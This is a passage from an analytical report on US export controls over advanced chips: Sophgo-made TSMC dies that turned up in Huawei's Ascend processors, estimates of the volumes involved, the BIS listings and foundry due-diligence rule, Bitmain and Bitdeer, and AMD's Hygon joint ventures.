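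If the match is right, coincidence is very unlikely, because two companies working separately do not arrive at the same arrangement of billions of transistors. SMIC was also making the 910B in China, but a layout drawn for SMIC's process will not work at TSMC. Somebody must therefore have had a version of Huawei's chip that followed TSMC's confidential design rules. Huawei is one possible source. CSIS notes that Huawei had planned, before the US restrictions, to produce a 7-nanometre AI chip at TSMC in 2020, and it may have kept much of that work.

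No public evidence shows who prepared the files for Sophgo's order, who paid for the wafers, where they went after TSMC shipped them, or who at Sophgo knew about it. Sophgo's managers may have ordered the dies for Huawei, someone may have used the company's account without their knowledge, or an intermediary may have bought the dies and passed them on. Sophgo denied both direct and indirect business with Huawei. Because its dies matched those found in Huawei processors, that denial can be accurate only if the company did not know where its dies were going.

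American accounts often say the chips reached Huawei through a shell company. CSIS refers to "Huawei shell companies" and reports that an unnamed Taiwanese official told the *New York Times* that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei". The official's remark supports the claim that Huawei received the chips but doesn't show how. "Shell company" is also a poor description of Sophgo, which had several processor families of its own, some derived from Bitmain's and some based on the open RISC-V design standard. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, alleged that Huawei had obtained wafers through "Bitmain / Sophgo" and many other established Chinese design firms. If that is correct, Sophgo was one of several suppliers, and closing its TSMC account would have stopped only some of the wafers from reaching Huawei.

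### How many dies Huawei obtained

That article, published days after the discovery, put the quantity at "thousands" of advanced wafers and treated this as a small amount beside the tens of thousands that SMIC had run for Huawei's AI chips. Estimates soon rose. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gave a figure of more than 2.9 million. It does not set out a calculation and refers to earlier work for the details.

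CSIS gives the area of the die as 665.61 square millimetres and estimates that about 80 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. At that rate, even 9,000 wafers, the most that "thousands" can reasonably mean, would hold only 720,000 dies. The 2025 SemiAnalysis estimate is four times that and would need more than 36,000 wafers. The firm had evidently learned more in the meantime, but such a large revision in eleven months is a reason to treat the later figure with some caution too.

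Politicians have used similar numbers. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote of "nearly three million chips" in December 2025, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote of "potentially millions" in July 2026. Neither gave a separate count, so their statements add little to the two estimates.

A 910B uses one compute die and a 910C uses two. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, the step that joins the two dies with their memory. The table applies these figures to both estimates.

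| Dies from TSMC | Wafers, at 80 dies each | Processors if all became 910Bs | Processors if all became 910Cs | Working 910Cs at 75% survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 million | 25,000 | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 750,000 |
| 2.9 million | 36,250 | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | about 1.09 million |

Patel and colleagues also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the other 152,000 were 910Bs, the 2025 processors would contain about 1.46 million dies. The 2024 processors would contain 507,000 dies if all were 910Bs, and about 760,000 if almost half were 910Cs. The total for both years is 2.0 to 2.2 million dies, or about 2.4 to 2.8 million counting those lost when 910Cs fail in packaging.

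On these figures, 2.9 million dies from TSMC would have been just enough for every Ascend processor that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. If TSMC supplied only two million, packaging losses would have left Huawei short, and SMIC would have had to make the rest.

The calculation is incomplete because Huawei was also using SMIC's dies, and TSMC's share of the processors it shipped is unknown. It is unclear whether the estimates count every die on the wafers or only the working ones. The calculation also assumes that no 910B failed in packaging and that Huawei used every die it had, although it probably kept some in reserve. The 2025 shipment figure is a forecast made in September of that year.

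Memory was a separate limit on Huawei's production. SemiAnalysis calculated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. It expected a shortage of HBM to hold back production from the end of 2025, and expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026.

The SemiAnalysis article makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. It argues that Huawei depended on the TSMC dies through 2024 and 2025, and that production would have been much lower without them. But it also forecasts that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is about 2.5 million dies, well above what Huawei needed for the processors it was expected to ship that year. If that forecast is right, the TSMC dies mattered most in 2024, while SMIC was still struggling with its production line.

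Even the lower estimate represents a lot of computing power. CSIS cites a reported assessment by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that a 910C delivers about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a trained model. On that basis, the 750,000 working 910Cs in the table's first row would equal about 450,000 H100s for this kind of work. DeepSeek reportedly found the Ascend chips unattractive for training new models.

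### The November 2024 order and the January 2025 listings

The Commerce Department first moved to restrict supply, ordering TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping certain advanced chips used for AI to customers in China. Because the order applied only to TSMC and did not require a new regulation, it could take effect within days.

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS released two rules. One, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), listed 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore. BIS had to list each company separately, though most have Sophgo, Sophon or a related Chinese term in their names. Their addresses include Beijing, Chengdu, Qingdao, Wuhan, Wuxi and Xiamen.

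Suppliers now need a licence to provide any of the 16 companies with items under US jurisdiction, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. The entries also carry footnote 4, which extends the requirement to chips made abroad with US technology, so TSMC needs a licence to supply Sophgo even with chips made entirely in Taiwan.

BIS gave the same reasons for listing the whole group. It found that the companies had supported or contributed to the development of advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, that they supplied Chinese public security bodies, and that they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei". The last finding is weaker than the claims in much of the press coverage. BIS did not state that Sophgo had delivered dies to Huawei, a finding that a listing does not require, and it did not mention the teardown.

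One of the two Singapore companies was Sophgo's subsidiary. The other, PowerAir, had an address in the business district. BIS did not explain what PowerAir had done or how it was connected to Sophgo. Its listing suggests that officials saw it as part of the same network, but the notice contains no evidence about any particular shipment.

The Sophgo listing covered 16 companies, but press reports gave a higher count. The South China Morning Post wrote that Sophgo and companies linked to it were among 25 firms in China and two in Singapore. Both counts include two Singapore firms, so the difference is 11 Chinese companies. The newspaper cited government "postings" in the plural, and it almost certainly combined notices published at the same time, which covered 27 companies in total.

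The official notice is inconsistent about one name. Its explanation refers to Chengdu Suanfeng Technology, but the legal entry, which includes the address, is for Chengdu Suanze Technology. Suppliers check customers' names against the list, so an error like this can cause confusion.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

The second rule addressed the weakness the case had exposed. BIS wanted foundries to rely on facts they could verify, so it based the rule on the manufacturing process, which a foundry always knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package, which it can confirm with the packaging company.

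Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process belongs to the most tightly controlled class of AI chips and needs a licence. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) lists three ways to overcome this presumption.

The first is for a trusted designer to attest that the chip falls below the performance limit. BIS initially named 33 "approved" designers, including AMD, Apple, MediaTek, Nvidia and Realtek. Smaller firms can qualify as "authorised" designers if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of a group of countries that mostly belong to the same export control arrangements as the United States. They cannot have an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

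The other two ways depend on packaging. The foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and the other excluded places, and verify the number of transistors, or an approved packaging company can do so. BIS initially approved 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. The chip must have fewer than 30 billion transistors, with higher limits from 2027 for chips without HBM. The old warning sign was 50 billion transistors and applied only to products with HBM.

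ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* explains that the rule calls a foundry a "front-end fabricator" and an outside packaging company an "OSAT". The rule assigns most of the due diligence to foundries because only a few can make advanced chips, while there are many designers and packagers.

A foundry that works for an authorised designer must send BIS a quarterly report of the products and quantities sold and complete a questionnaire about the customer. The questions include whether a freight forwarder appears as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. An unexplained "yes" is a red flag that the foundry must investigate before it ships.

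Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has had to apply for full approval to keep it, and the status ends 180 days after the application. Companies that applied in mid-April 2026 would therefore lose it in mid-October unless BIS had approved them by then.

Sophgo could not have qualified as a trusted designer, because it is based in Beijing. If it had asked TSMC to send unpackaged wafers to China, TSMC would have had to presume that the dies needed a licence. Sophgo could have avoided that presumption only by having TSMC or an approved company package the dies, and the packager would have counted the transistors and seen the finished product. The rule would probably have stopped the orders, or at least made them much harder to disguise.

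CSIS warned that a chip designer already approved by BIS might be tempted by the money to order chips on Huawei's behalf. Patel and colleagues allege that Huawei went on using TSMC through shell companies for products other than AI processors. They believe that TSMC made switch chips for Huawei's AI systems, and also its Kunpeng 930 server processor, on a 5-nanometre process more advanced than the one used for the Ascend. No authority has confirmed these conclusions, which are the firm's own. They point to a limit of the rule, which concentrates on large AI chips. A smaller processor may fall within the rule's transistor limit and still be illegal to supply if Huawei is the real customer, in which case the outcome again depends on what the foundry knows.

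### Whether the rule still applies

The due-diligence rule establishes which chips a foundry must treat as controlled, but it does not itself require a licence for them. For most of the world, that requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, another January 2025 regulation. According to Cleary, it extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips from a group of restricted countries to every destination.

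The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it, and promised a replacement. Fourteen months later the replacement had still not appeared, according to a letter from Warren to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Warren argues that the announcement accidentally removed the licence requirement that the due-diligence rule depended on. A foundry might have to presume that a chip is highly controlled, yet need no licence to send it to Malaysia.

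The gap concerns designers in third countries that conceal a Chinese connection. It matters less for orders placed openly from China, because the older rules require a licence for advanced chips going there or to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent. Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the end of the AI Diffusion Rule but has raised the same problem. He wrote to BIS that it was unclear whether foundries could export unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without carrying out the checks.

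In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it would enforce licence requirements for advanced chips sold to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is located. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) pointed out that the guidance did not mention any duty on chip producers to ensure that their orders do not go to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. In June, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to directly address overseas units of Chinese firms that order custom chips. In their letter, quoted by the Miami Herald, they wrote that leaving the gap open would substantially undermine every other restriction on China's access to advanced computing.

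BIS then published answers to common questions on 17 June. The file name originally began with "fdd-faqs", which suggests that someone had planned to cover foundry due diligence. The text did not discuss the rule, and BIS later changed the file name without explanation, according to the Senate Banking Committee letter.

Kessler told a House committee in July that a manufacturer that supplied advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. That is correct but does not fully answer the critics, because a convincing front company gives a foundry no reason for suspicion, and the due-diligence rule was supposed to make foundries check even when nothing looked wrong. Warren asked for BIS's correspondence with foundries and the quarterly reports by 7 August.

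The uncertainty continued into August 2026, when Alper reported for Reuters on Moolenaar's request and the House Select Committee on China publicised it in *Moolenaar* (2026). The rule remains in the regulations, and a cautious foundry will follow it, but BIS has not publicly confirmed that it enforces the worldwide part. The rules that take effect on 19 November 2026, which the invented example applied to Lin's employer, should help when a designer's ultimate parent is known but will be less useful against a company that lies about its owner.

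### What TSMC may owe

The US investigation of TSMC involves two legal questions. One is whether TSMC knew, or had reason to know, that Huawei was behind the orders. The other is whether the die was powerful enough to need a licence for any Chinese customer. If it was, TSMC would have needed a licence to supply Sophgo because of its Beijing address, even without any link to Huawei.

The answer to the second question depends partly on when TSMC shipped the wafers. Before October 2022 there was no general limit on AI chips for China. For the following year, a chip was restricted only if it exceeded the limits on both processing power and connection speed, so a designer could have declared a fast chip with slow connections. The October 2023 revision removed that option. The dates of Sophgo's orders are not public.

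In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. An analyst quoted by Tweakers thought TSMC might be liable because the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei had been too high. That argument depends on what TSMC should have suspected, so it would not require proof that anyone there knew where the technology was going.

Two later settlements give an idea of the size of penalties. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million over shipments worth about $126 million, sent through its Korean subsidiary to a listed Chinese customer. *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that this was twice the value of the transactions, the maximum the law allows. The German company Bosch agreed to pay much less in proportion,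 $36 million for $72 million in sales to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*).

If the same ceiling applied to TSMC, a $1 billion penalty would require at least $500 million in unlawful sales, or about $170 per die for 2.9 million dies and $250 per die for 2 million. At the rate Bosch paid, the sales would have to total $2 billion. The reported penalty therefore makes sense only if investigators believe the orders were large, which fits the later estimates better than the "thousands" of wafers first suggested.

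In December 2025 Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable" for the chips (House Select Committee on China, *Chinese Chip Production Lags Far Behind U.S. Thanks To American Export Controls*, 2025). He did not mention a penalty, and he may have meant the orders and rules that BIS had already issued. By early October 2026 neither the US government nor TSMC had announced a charge, a settlement or the end of the investigation.

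## Bitmain and Bitdeer since Sophgo was blacklisted

The January 2025 listing named Sophgo and 15 related companies. It did not name Bitmain, whose AI chip business gave rise to Sophgo, so Bitmain could keep buying from TSMC. In June 2025, J.P. Morgan analysts still counted Bitmain among TSMC's top Chinese customers and expected it, along with Apple and AMD, to drive demand for TSMC's next generation of processes, according to The Wire China.

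Because of the listing, Bitmain now needs a licence to pass Sophgo anything under US jurisdiction. The suspended Affiliates Rule would add no further restriction, because nobody has reported that Sophgo owns any part of Bitmain.

### The recorded ties to Sophgo

Zhan Ketuan, also known as Micree Zhan, co-founded Bitmain and is one of its largest shareholders. He also has a 22.6% beneficial stake in Sophgo, the largest of any individual, according to corporate data cited by The Wire China. A beneficial owner ultimately profits from the shares, even if someone else holds them on paper. The stake gives Zhan a reason to want Sophgo to succeed and probably some influence over it, but not majority control. Shareholders do not normally handle a company's design files.

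Zhou Feng, a senior Bitmain executive and Zhan's brother-in-law, held supervisory posts at Sophgo subsidiaries until January and February 2025, around the time of the listing. A supervisor in a Chinese company checks on the directors and the accounts, so a Bitmain executive could see how Sophgo was run, but the posts reveal little about engineering. His departure is consistent with either a clean break or an attempt only to make the records look better.

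In mid-2025 Bitmain and Bitdeer still leased offices on adjacent floors of a building in Beijing's Haidian district. Their engineers could easily discuss a chip layout in person, which would leave no shipping record. But the building has many other tenants, and the leases do not prove that any such conversation took place.

In *Bitmain’s AI chips are real—and radioactive*, an article for engineers considering the chips, Peddie reports that Sophgo used a Bitmain email address in 2023 to write to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio emissions from electronic devices. This suggests the companies still shared staff or computer systems at least two years after Bitmain says it had separated from its AI business. It could also mean that one employee kept using an old account. Peddie misdates the Sophgo listing to December 2024, so his other details may also be wrong.

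Irene Gao, Bitmain's president of mining, told The Wire China that there was "no equity relationship or business overlap" between the companies. She said that Zhou had only advised the Sophgo subsidiaries and had no part in their daily work, and that Bitmain was neither aware of nor involved in Zhan's other investments. Bitmain and Zhan have both said they had nothing to do with the Sophgo chips found in Huawei processors, and nobody has formally accused Bitmain of wrongdoing over those chips.

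The first part of this denial may be literally true, since two companies with the same large shareholder have no equity relationship if neither owns shares in the other. The claim that Bitmain did not know about Zhan's investments is harder to accept, because one of its executives held posts at Sophgo subsidiaries and, according to Peddie, Zhan returned as Bitmain's chief executive in 2021.

The product catalogue comes closer than any of these ties to showing that a chip design moved from one company to the other. Bitmain began developing its Sophon AI chips in 2017 or 2018, and Peddie writes that Zhan founded Sophgo in 2019 to sell them. Some of the chips still carry model numbers beginning with "BM", such as the BM1688, which Sophgo also sells as the SG2300X. The designs, or the right to use them, must have passed to Sophgo, probably along with some of the people who worked on them.

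The date of this transfer is unclear. Gao dates the spin-off of Bitmain's AI business to 2021, while Peddie says Sophgo started up in 2019, and neither explains how the companies divided the engineers and files between those dates. Either date is before the US controls on AI chips of October 2022. The chips were also too weak to fall under those controls later. Peddie gives the BM1684X a speed of 32 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is a total processing performance of 256, and the lowest threshold for the most tightly controlled class is 1,600. As far as the public record shows, the only reasonably certain transfer of technology between Bitmain and Sophgo was therefore lawful under the US chip rules.

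### Bitdeer

Wu Jihan, Bitmain's other founder, owned 20% of the company at the start, against Zhan's 36%, and ran the commercial side while Zhan developed the chips. At a closed board meeting in October 2019, Wu removed Zhan from all his positions. Zhan went to court and regained control, and Wu resigned in January 2021. He took with him Bitdeer, a former division of Bitmain that mines Bitcoin and has since begun to design its own mining chips.

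Bitdeer's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to US regulators for 2024, lists the Cayman Islands as the company's place of incorporation, Singapore as its head office and Wu as its chief executive. Bitdeer joined Nasdaq in April 2023 by merging with a listed company set up to make an acquisition.

The US chip rules classify a company by where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so on paper Bitdeer is Singaporean. *TSMC to Make Chips for Cryptominer Bitdeer at New US Fab*, a January 2025 article in the Taipei newsletter Culpium, argues that Bitdeer is probably still Chinese. Its evidence is that major shareholders used to be Bitmain executives and that most of the lawyers on the merger worked in their firms' China practices. This is weak evidence of where Bitdeer is managed. Records of where its directors meet and its engineers work would be stronger.

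Chiang Min-yen, the researcher who investigated Bitmain's hiring in Taiwan, told Culpium that Bitdeer fits a pattern in which Bitmain and Sophgo use business divisions "to bypass regulations". He also said it was unclear whether Bitdeer had done this or broken any export control. A quarrel between Bitmain's founders explains Bitdeer's split from the company at least as well as an attempt to avoid regulations does. Wu lost the fight for control of Bitmain and left with Bitdeer years before the US had a rule on AI chips.

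Culpium found no clear connection between Bitdeer and Huawei or any other banned Chinese company, and reports that Wu left Bitmain partly because he opposed its move into AI. His opposition matters less now that Bitdeer has an AI business of its own. Its annual report lists "HPC and AI cloud", which means renting out high-performance computers to customers who run AI models. Bitdeer has to buy AI chips for this, though it doesn't have to design them. According to Holland & Knight, from 19 November 2026 the most advanced chips will generally require a US licence to enter Singapore, and a separate control will cover data centres anywhere that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to Chinese companies. Bitdeer's AI business is therefore more exposed to the chip rules than its mining business.

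### Why mining chips fall outside the AI-chip rules

Bitmain and Bitdeer order chips made on some of the same advanced processes that AI processor designers use, but the two kinds of chips perform different calculations.

Bitcoin mining is repeated guessing. A mining chip takes an 80-byte block of data containing a number it can vary, and runs the block twice through a function called SHA-256. If the output is not below a target, the chip changes the number and tries again. SHA-256 consists of additions, shifts and logical operations on 32-bit numbers, with no multiplication.

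Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplication. To compute an artificial neuron's output, a chip multiplies each input by a stored weight and adds the product to a running total. Total processing performance, the measure used in the US rules, counts these multiply-accumulate operations. A chip with no circuits for them scores zero, no matter how advanced its manufacturing process is.

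Mining chips fall outside the rule even though they are fast. Each guess takes about 1,200 additions on 32-bit numbers. A chip that makes half a trillion guesses per second, a realistic speed for one of the hundreds of small chips in a modern mining machine, performs 600 trillion additions per second. If the rule counted additions in the same way as multiply-accumulate operations, the chip would score 600 × 32 = 19,200, four times the 4,800 threshold.

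Still, the choice of arithmetic in the rule makes sense. Huawei could not run an AI model on Bitcoin chips, however many it had, because their circuits are fixed and they have nowhere to store a neural network's weights.

Under the foundry due-diligence rule of 2025, TSMC must presume that a chip made on such an advanced process is a controlled AI chip. Bitmain, like Sophgo, is based in Beijing and cannot be a trusted designer, so TSMC has to overcome the presumption through approved packaging and a transistor count. A small mining chip has far fewer transistors than the limit. TSMC would probably have to do the same for Bitdeer, because Singapore is in neither of the country groups whose designers can become "authorised". For both companies the rule adds paperwork and limits their choice of packaging firm, but it should not stop a legitimate order.

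### What mining experience is worth to an AI designer

Peddie argues that Bitmain's mining expertise carried over directly to AI chips for cameras and similar devices, because both need massively parallel arithmetic, custom memory and high speed on limited power. He is right about the arithmetic and the power. A mining chip is one small calculating unit copied many times, and so is much of an AI chip. Engineers who have made such an array run at very low voltage on a new TSMC process can apply much of what they know to the next array.

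Miners also tend to get that experience early. Company insiders told Culpium that mining firms bought wafers regardless of yield, the share of working chips on each wafer, which made them valuable customers. A new process usually has poor yields at first, and a customer willing to buy the wafers anyway can start learning the process before more demanding buyers arrive.

The point about memory is less convincing for Bitcoin mining chips, which need hardly any. In a large AI processor, supplying data to the calculating units fast enough is one of the hardest parts of the design. Bitmain also makes machines for Zcash, a currency whose mining calculation needs much more memory, and that work is a little closer to designing an AI processor. But a large AI processor also needs fast links to other processors and software that can divide a model among them, and designing mining machines gives engineers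 little experience with either.

Bitmain's own AI chips suggest how much the experience helped it. The BM1684X, with a performance of 256, is a respectable processor for a camera system but far less powerful than a data-centre chip. Chiang told The Wire China that doing business with Bitmain was risky, and that "we need to understand" whether its technology could contribute to China's AI industry. Based on the published evidence, it could help with small AI chips and with the physical design of large ones. Whether Bitmain's engineers are giving Sophgo or anyone else that help is unknown.

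### TSMC's claim that it can tell the difference

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, addressed the question when the company presented its results in January 2025, the week Sophgo was blacklisted. Culpium paraphrases him as saying that the US government worries mainly about AI chips and much less about chips for cars or consumer electronics. TSMC can therefore help its customers get approval for harmless products, and it has the expertise to tell an AI chip from a mining chip.

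This is believable for a Bitcoin chip. Its layout would show one small hashing unit repeated across the die with almost no memory, whereas a large AI processor has big blocks of memory and wide connections to additional memory. BIS considers it difficult to work out an AI chip's exact performance from its design file, but recognising this difference in layout is much easier.

However, the claim does not address what went wrong with Sophgo. Sophgo sold AI processors openly, so TSMC did not need to work out whether it was an AI designer. Being able to recognise mining chips makes it safer to supply them to Bitmain, but it would not reveal the real customer behind an order for something else.

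TSMC has also been cautious about where it makes these chips. Culpium, citing unnamed sources, reported that TSMC had planned and then dropped production for Bitmain at its new factory in Arizona, and that it would begin making Bitdeer's chips there in early 2025. TSMC neither confirmed nor denied the Bitdeer plan. It said it complied with export controls and would investigate and inform the Commerce Department if it saw a potential problem.

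### The customs holds of 2024–25

In November 2024, a few weeks after the discovery of the Sophgo die, American importers reported that US Customs and Border Protection was holding up Chinese mining machines. The delays worsened over the winter. Ethan Vera, chief operating officer of the mining company Luxor, told The Wire China that the agency had stopped millions of dollars' worth of his firm's equipment. The agency began releasing machines in late February 2025.

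The timing made a link with Sophgo look likely, but two former senior customs officials said they knew of none. Vera's goods came from several manufacturers, which also suggests that the agency was not simply pursuing Sophgo's affiliates. The Entity List gives customs officers no power to block imports from a listed company's unlisted affiliates, though it might prompt them to inspect those imports more closely.

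Bitmain attributed the detentions to routine FCC concerns and said that "nothing out of the ordinary was found", according to The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025). The Block was summarising a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources said that officials conducting a security inquiry had also examined the chips and software of machines stopped at ports. Both accounts can be true, since one agency may hold a machine over its radio emissions while another inspects it.

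The two sides also disagree about how the holds ended. One of the former officials said that customs released the machines under legal pressure from Bitmain and other manufacturers. Gao called that "speculative and misleading" and said that Bitmain and its customers had worked with the agency to clear the goods. She also said that there were only a few random incidents before February, which is hard to reconcile with Vera's experience that winter.

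### The Homeland Security inquiry

Bloomberg reported the inquiry, called Operation Red Sunset, on 21 November 2025, citing a US official and six other people. The Department of Homeland Security led the inquiry, which examined whether someone could control Bitmain's machines remotely to spy or to damage the power grid. Large mines use as much electricity as a small town, and a grid must balance supply and demand, so switching many mines off or on at once could cause serious disruption. Investigators also looked at possible evasion of tariffs and import taxes.

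The inquiry was about what Bitmain's machines might do inside the United States, which is a different concern from the one about Sophgo. As reported, it did not examine whether Bitmain had passed chip technology to anyone in China, so even a finding against the company would not answer that question.

A similar suspicion arose in 2017, when Antminers, Bitmain's main product line, were reported to contain code that allowed remote shutdown. Bitmain said the code was an anti-theft feature and later patched it, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin miner Bitmain faces federal investigation over national security issues*. In 2025 Bitmain called the claim that it can control machines remotely "unequivocally false" and said it knew of no investigation by that name. The officials would not tell Bloomberg what they had found, and the department declined to comment.

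The Senate Intelligence Committee had already taken a harsher view in a July 2025 report, saying that the machines had "several disturbing vulnerabilities" and could be manipulated from China. Bitmain rejected the report's suggestion that the company had ties to the Chinese government.

### American Bitcoin and Senator Warren's letter

While officials were examining its machines, Bitmain was selling them to American Bitcoin, a mining company that the president's son Eric Trump co-founded in March 2025. American Bitcoin bought 16,000 machines for $314 million in August 2025, The Block reported from securities filings. Bitmain is private, and estimates of its sales vary widely. One unnamed executive put them at $2 billion to $3 billion a year, according to ChainCatcher's translation of a Bloomberg feature. If that is roughly right, the order was worth between a tenth and a sixth of Bitmain's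 annual sales.

American Bitcoin said it had tested the hardware extensively and found no weakness that would allow remote access. Trump officials have denied that the family's cryptocurrency businesses could influence federal investigations.

On 26 March, Senator Elizabeth Warren sent the commerce secretary the Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick re Bitmain* (2026). It cites reports that Bitmain gave American Bitcoin unusually generous terms, accepting pledged bitcoin instead of cash for equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Warren asked what BIS would do about Bitmain now that it had listed Sophgo, and whether mining equipment could pose a risk under the Commerce Department's rules on foreign communications technology. Those rules can restrict imports, so they fit the concern about remote access better than export controls do.

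The letter calls Sophgo "an affiliate of Bitmain" and says it "has been linked to" the diversion of AI chips to China's military. That goes further than the listing, in which BIS found a risk of diversion to Huawei. Warren's request for records covers communications from 20 January 2025 to 26 March 2025, which would leave out the August purchase. The second date is probably an error for 26 March 2026.

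Warren belongs to the minority party and cannot compel an answer. The department had not commented when the Turkish news report *Trump'ın Bitcoin şirketi senato radarına girdi* covered the letter that month. By then American Bitcoin owned about 89,000 machines.

### Factories in the United States

Gao said in mid-2025 that Bitmain would open a US headquarters and factory in Florida or Texas, hire 250 people and begin production by the summer of 2026. Bitdeer leased a building of about 188,000 square feet near Reno, Nevada, to assemble its own machines, according to *Bitdeer leases Nevada factory for U.S. ASIC miner manufacturing* (Wang, 2025). Bitdeer's newest chip design had missed its performance targets, and shareholders were suing over its delay.

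Assembly in the United States would protect customers from another winter of held shipments, at least of finished machines. It would do little to address either of the American concerns, because Bitmain would still write its machines' software and a factory in Texas would not change who owns shares in Sophgo.

Washington could still add Bitmain to the Entity List. Americans could still legally buy its machines, because the list does not restrict purchases from listed companies. But if BIS attached the same footnote as Sophgo's, TSMC would need a licence for every chip it made for Bitmain, and the supply of new machines would soon stop. American miners would be among the first to suffer. Bitmain has about 80% of the world market by the Cambridge University estimate that The Wire China cites, and 90% by Warren's.

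Those customers are still ordering. On 6 October 2026, Fortitude, an American Zcash miner, announced a non-binding commitment to buy up to $100 million of unreleased Bitmain equipment, with a refundable deposit of $20 million (The Block, *Fortitude expands Zcash mining push with up to $100 million equipment commitment*, 2026).

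## AMD's joint ventures with Hygon

AMD, the American processor maker, told its investors about its technology transfer, whereas outsiders have to infer what one company passed to another in the Bitmain and Sophgo cases. In February 2016, AMD formed two joint ventures with a Chinese partner and licensed a processor design to them. Its annual reports record the fee. The chips reached the Chinese market in 2018 under the name Hygon. In June 2019, the US government put the partner and both ventures on the Entity List.

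AMD was short of money. It lost $458 million before tax in 2016, even after booking $88 million from the new licence. Its partner wanted a Chinese processor that could run the many programs written for x86, the instruction set that AMD and Intel processors use.

### Who owned what

AMD's partner was Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC). Its majority owner was Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the notice that later blacklisted the group.

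AMD's *10-K* for 2016, its annual report to US regulators, states that AMD holds a majority stake in one venture and a minority stake in the other, but does not give percentages. The percentages usually cited come from press reports, including Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*.

| Company | AMD's share | THATIC's share | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) | 51% | 49% | Held the licensed processor design and ordered the silicon |
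| Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit (Hygon) | 30% | 70% | Adapted the design for China, then packaged and sold the chips |

Other published figures are less reliable. *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU* (Cutress and Wilson, 2020) states that AMD also owned at least 51% of THATIC. That contradicts both AMD's description of THATIC as a third party and the finding that Sugon was the majority owner. TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing in passing US chip tech to China* (2019) cites a filing that gave AMD 51% of Hygon, but adds that more recent reports put the stake at 30%. The filing's 51% probably refers to AMD's stake in HMC.

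AMD contributed patents but no cash to the two companies in exchange for its shares, and THATIC financed the operations. The ventures agreed to pay AMD $293 million for the licence as the work reached set milestones, plus a royalty on chip sales.

AMD booked $88 million of the $293 million in 2016, $52 million in 2017 and $60 million in 2019, for a total of $200 million by the end of 2019. Some press totals are higher because they include $86 million from 2018, which AMD attributes to a second agreement, signed in March 2017, for development work and intellectual property. AMD's annual report does not describe the product that agreement covered.

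### Why there were two companies

Intel and AMD both hold patents on x86, so a third company cannot simply start making x86 processors. Their 2009 cross-licence extends to subsidiaries in which one of them holds more than half the shares. HMC could qualify as such a subsidiary because AMD owned 51% of it, but Hygon, which was 70% Chinese-owned, could not.

This probably explains why the production process Cutress and Wilson describe is so complicated. AMD licensed the processor core to HMC, with a suggested layout for the rest of the chip. HMC sent Hygon the floorplan, which shows where each block sits, but not the RTL, the source code that describes what the logic does. Hygon proposed changes, and AMD engineers working at HMC accepted or rejected them. HMC then ordered the silicon from the foundry GlobalFoundries and sold it to Hygon, which packaged it in China.

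Hygon could sell x86 processors without an x86 licence of its own because it bought them from HMC. Once a licensed company has sold a chip, the patent holder generally has no claim against a later owner who resells it.

The Chinese side wanted a second company for a different reason. *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys'*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (O'Keeffe and Spegele, 2019), explains that a venture under Chinese control let the partners present the chip as a domestic product, which was a goal of the Chinese government. Current and former US security officials told the newspaper they believed AMD had chosen the structure to sidestep American regulations. AMD replied that it chose the structure for business and technological reasons, and to comply with regulations.

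AMD has the more convincing answer on export licences. Whether the design needed a licence depended on its contents and destination, and splitting the work between two companies in Chengdu changed neither.

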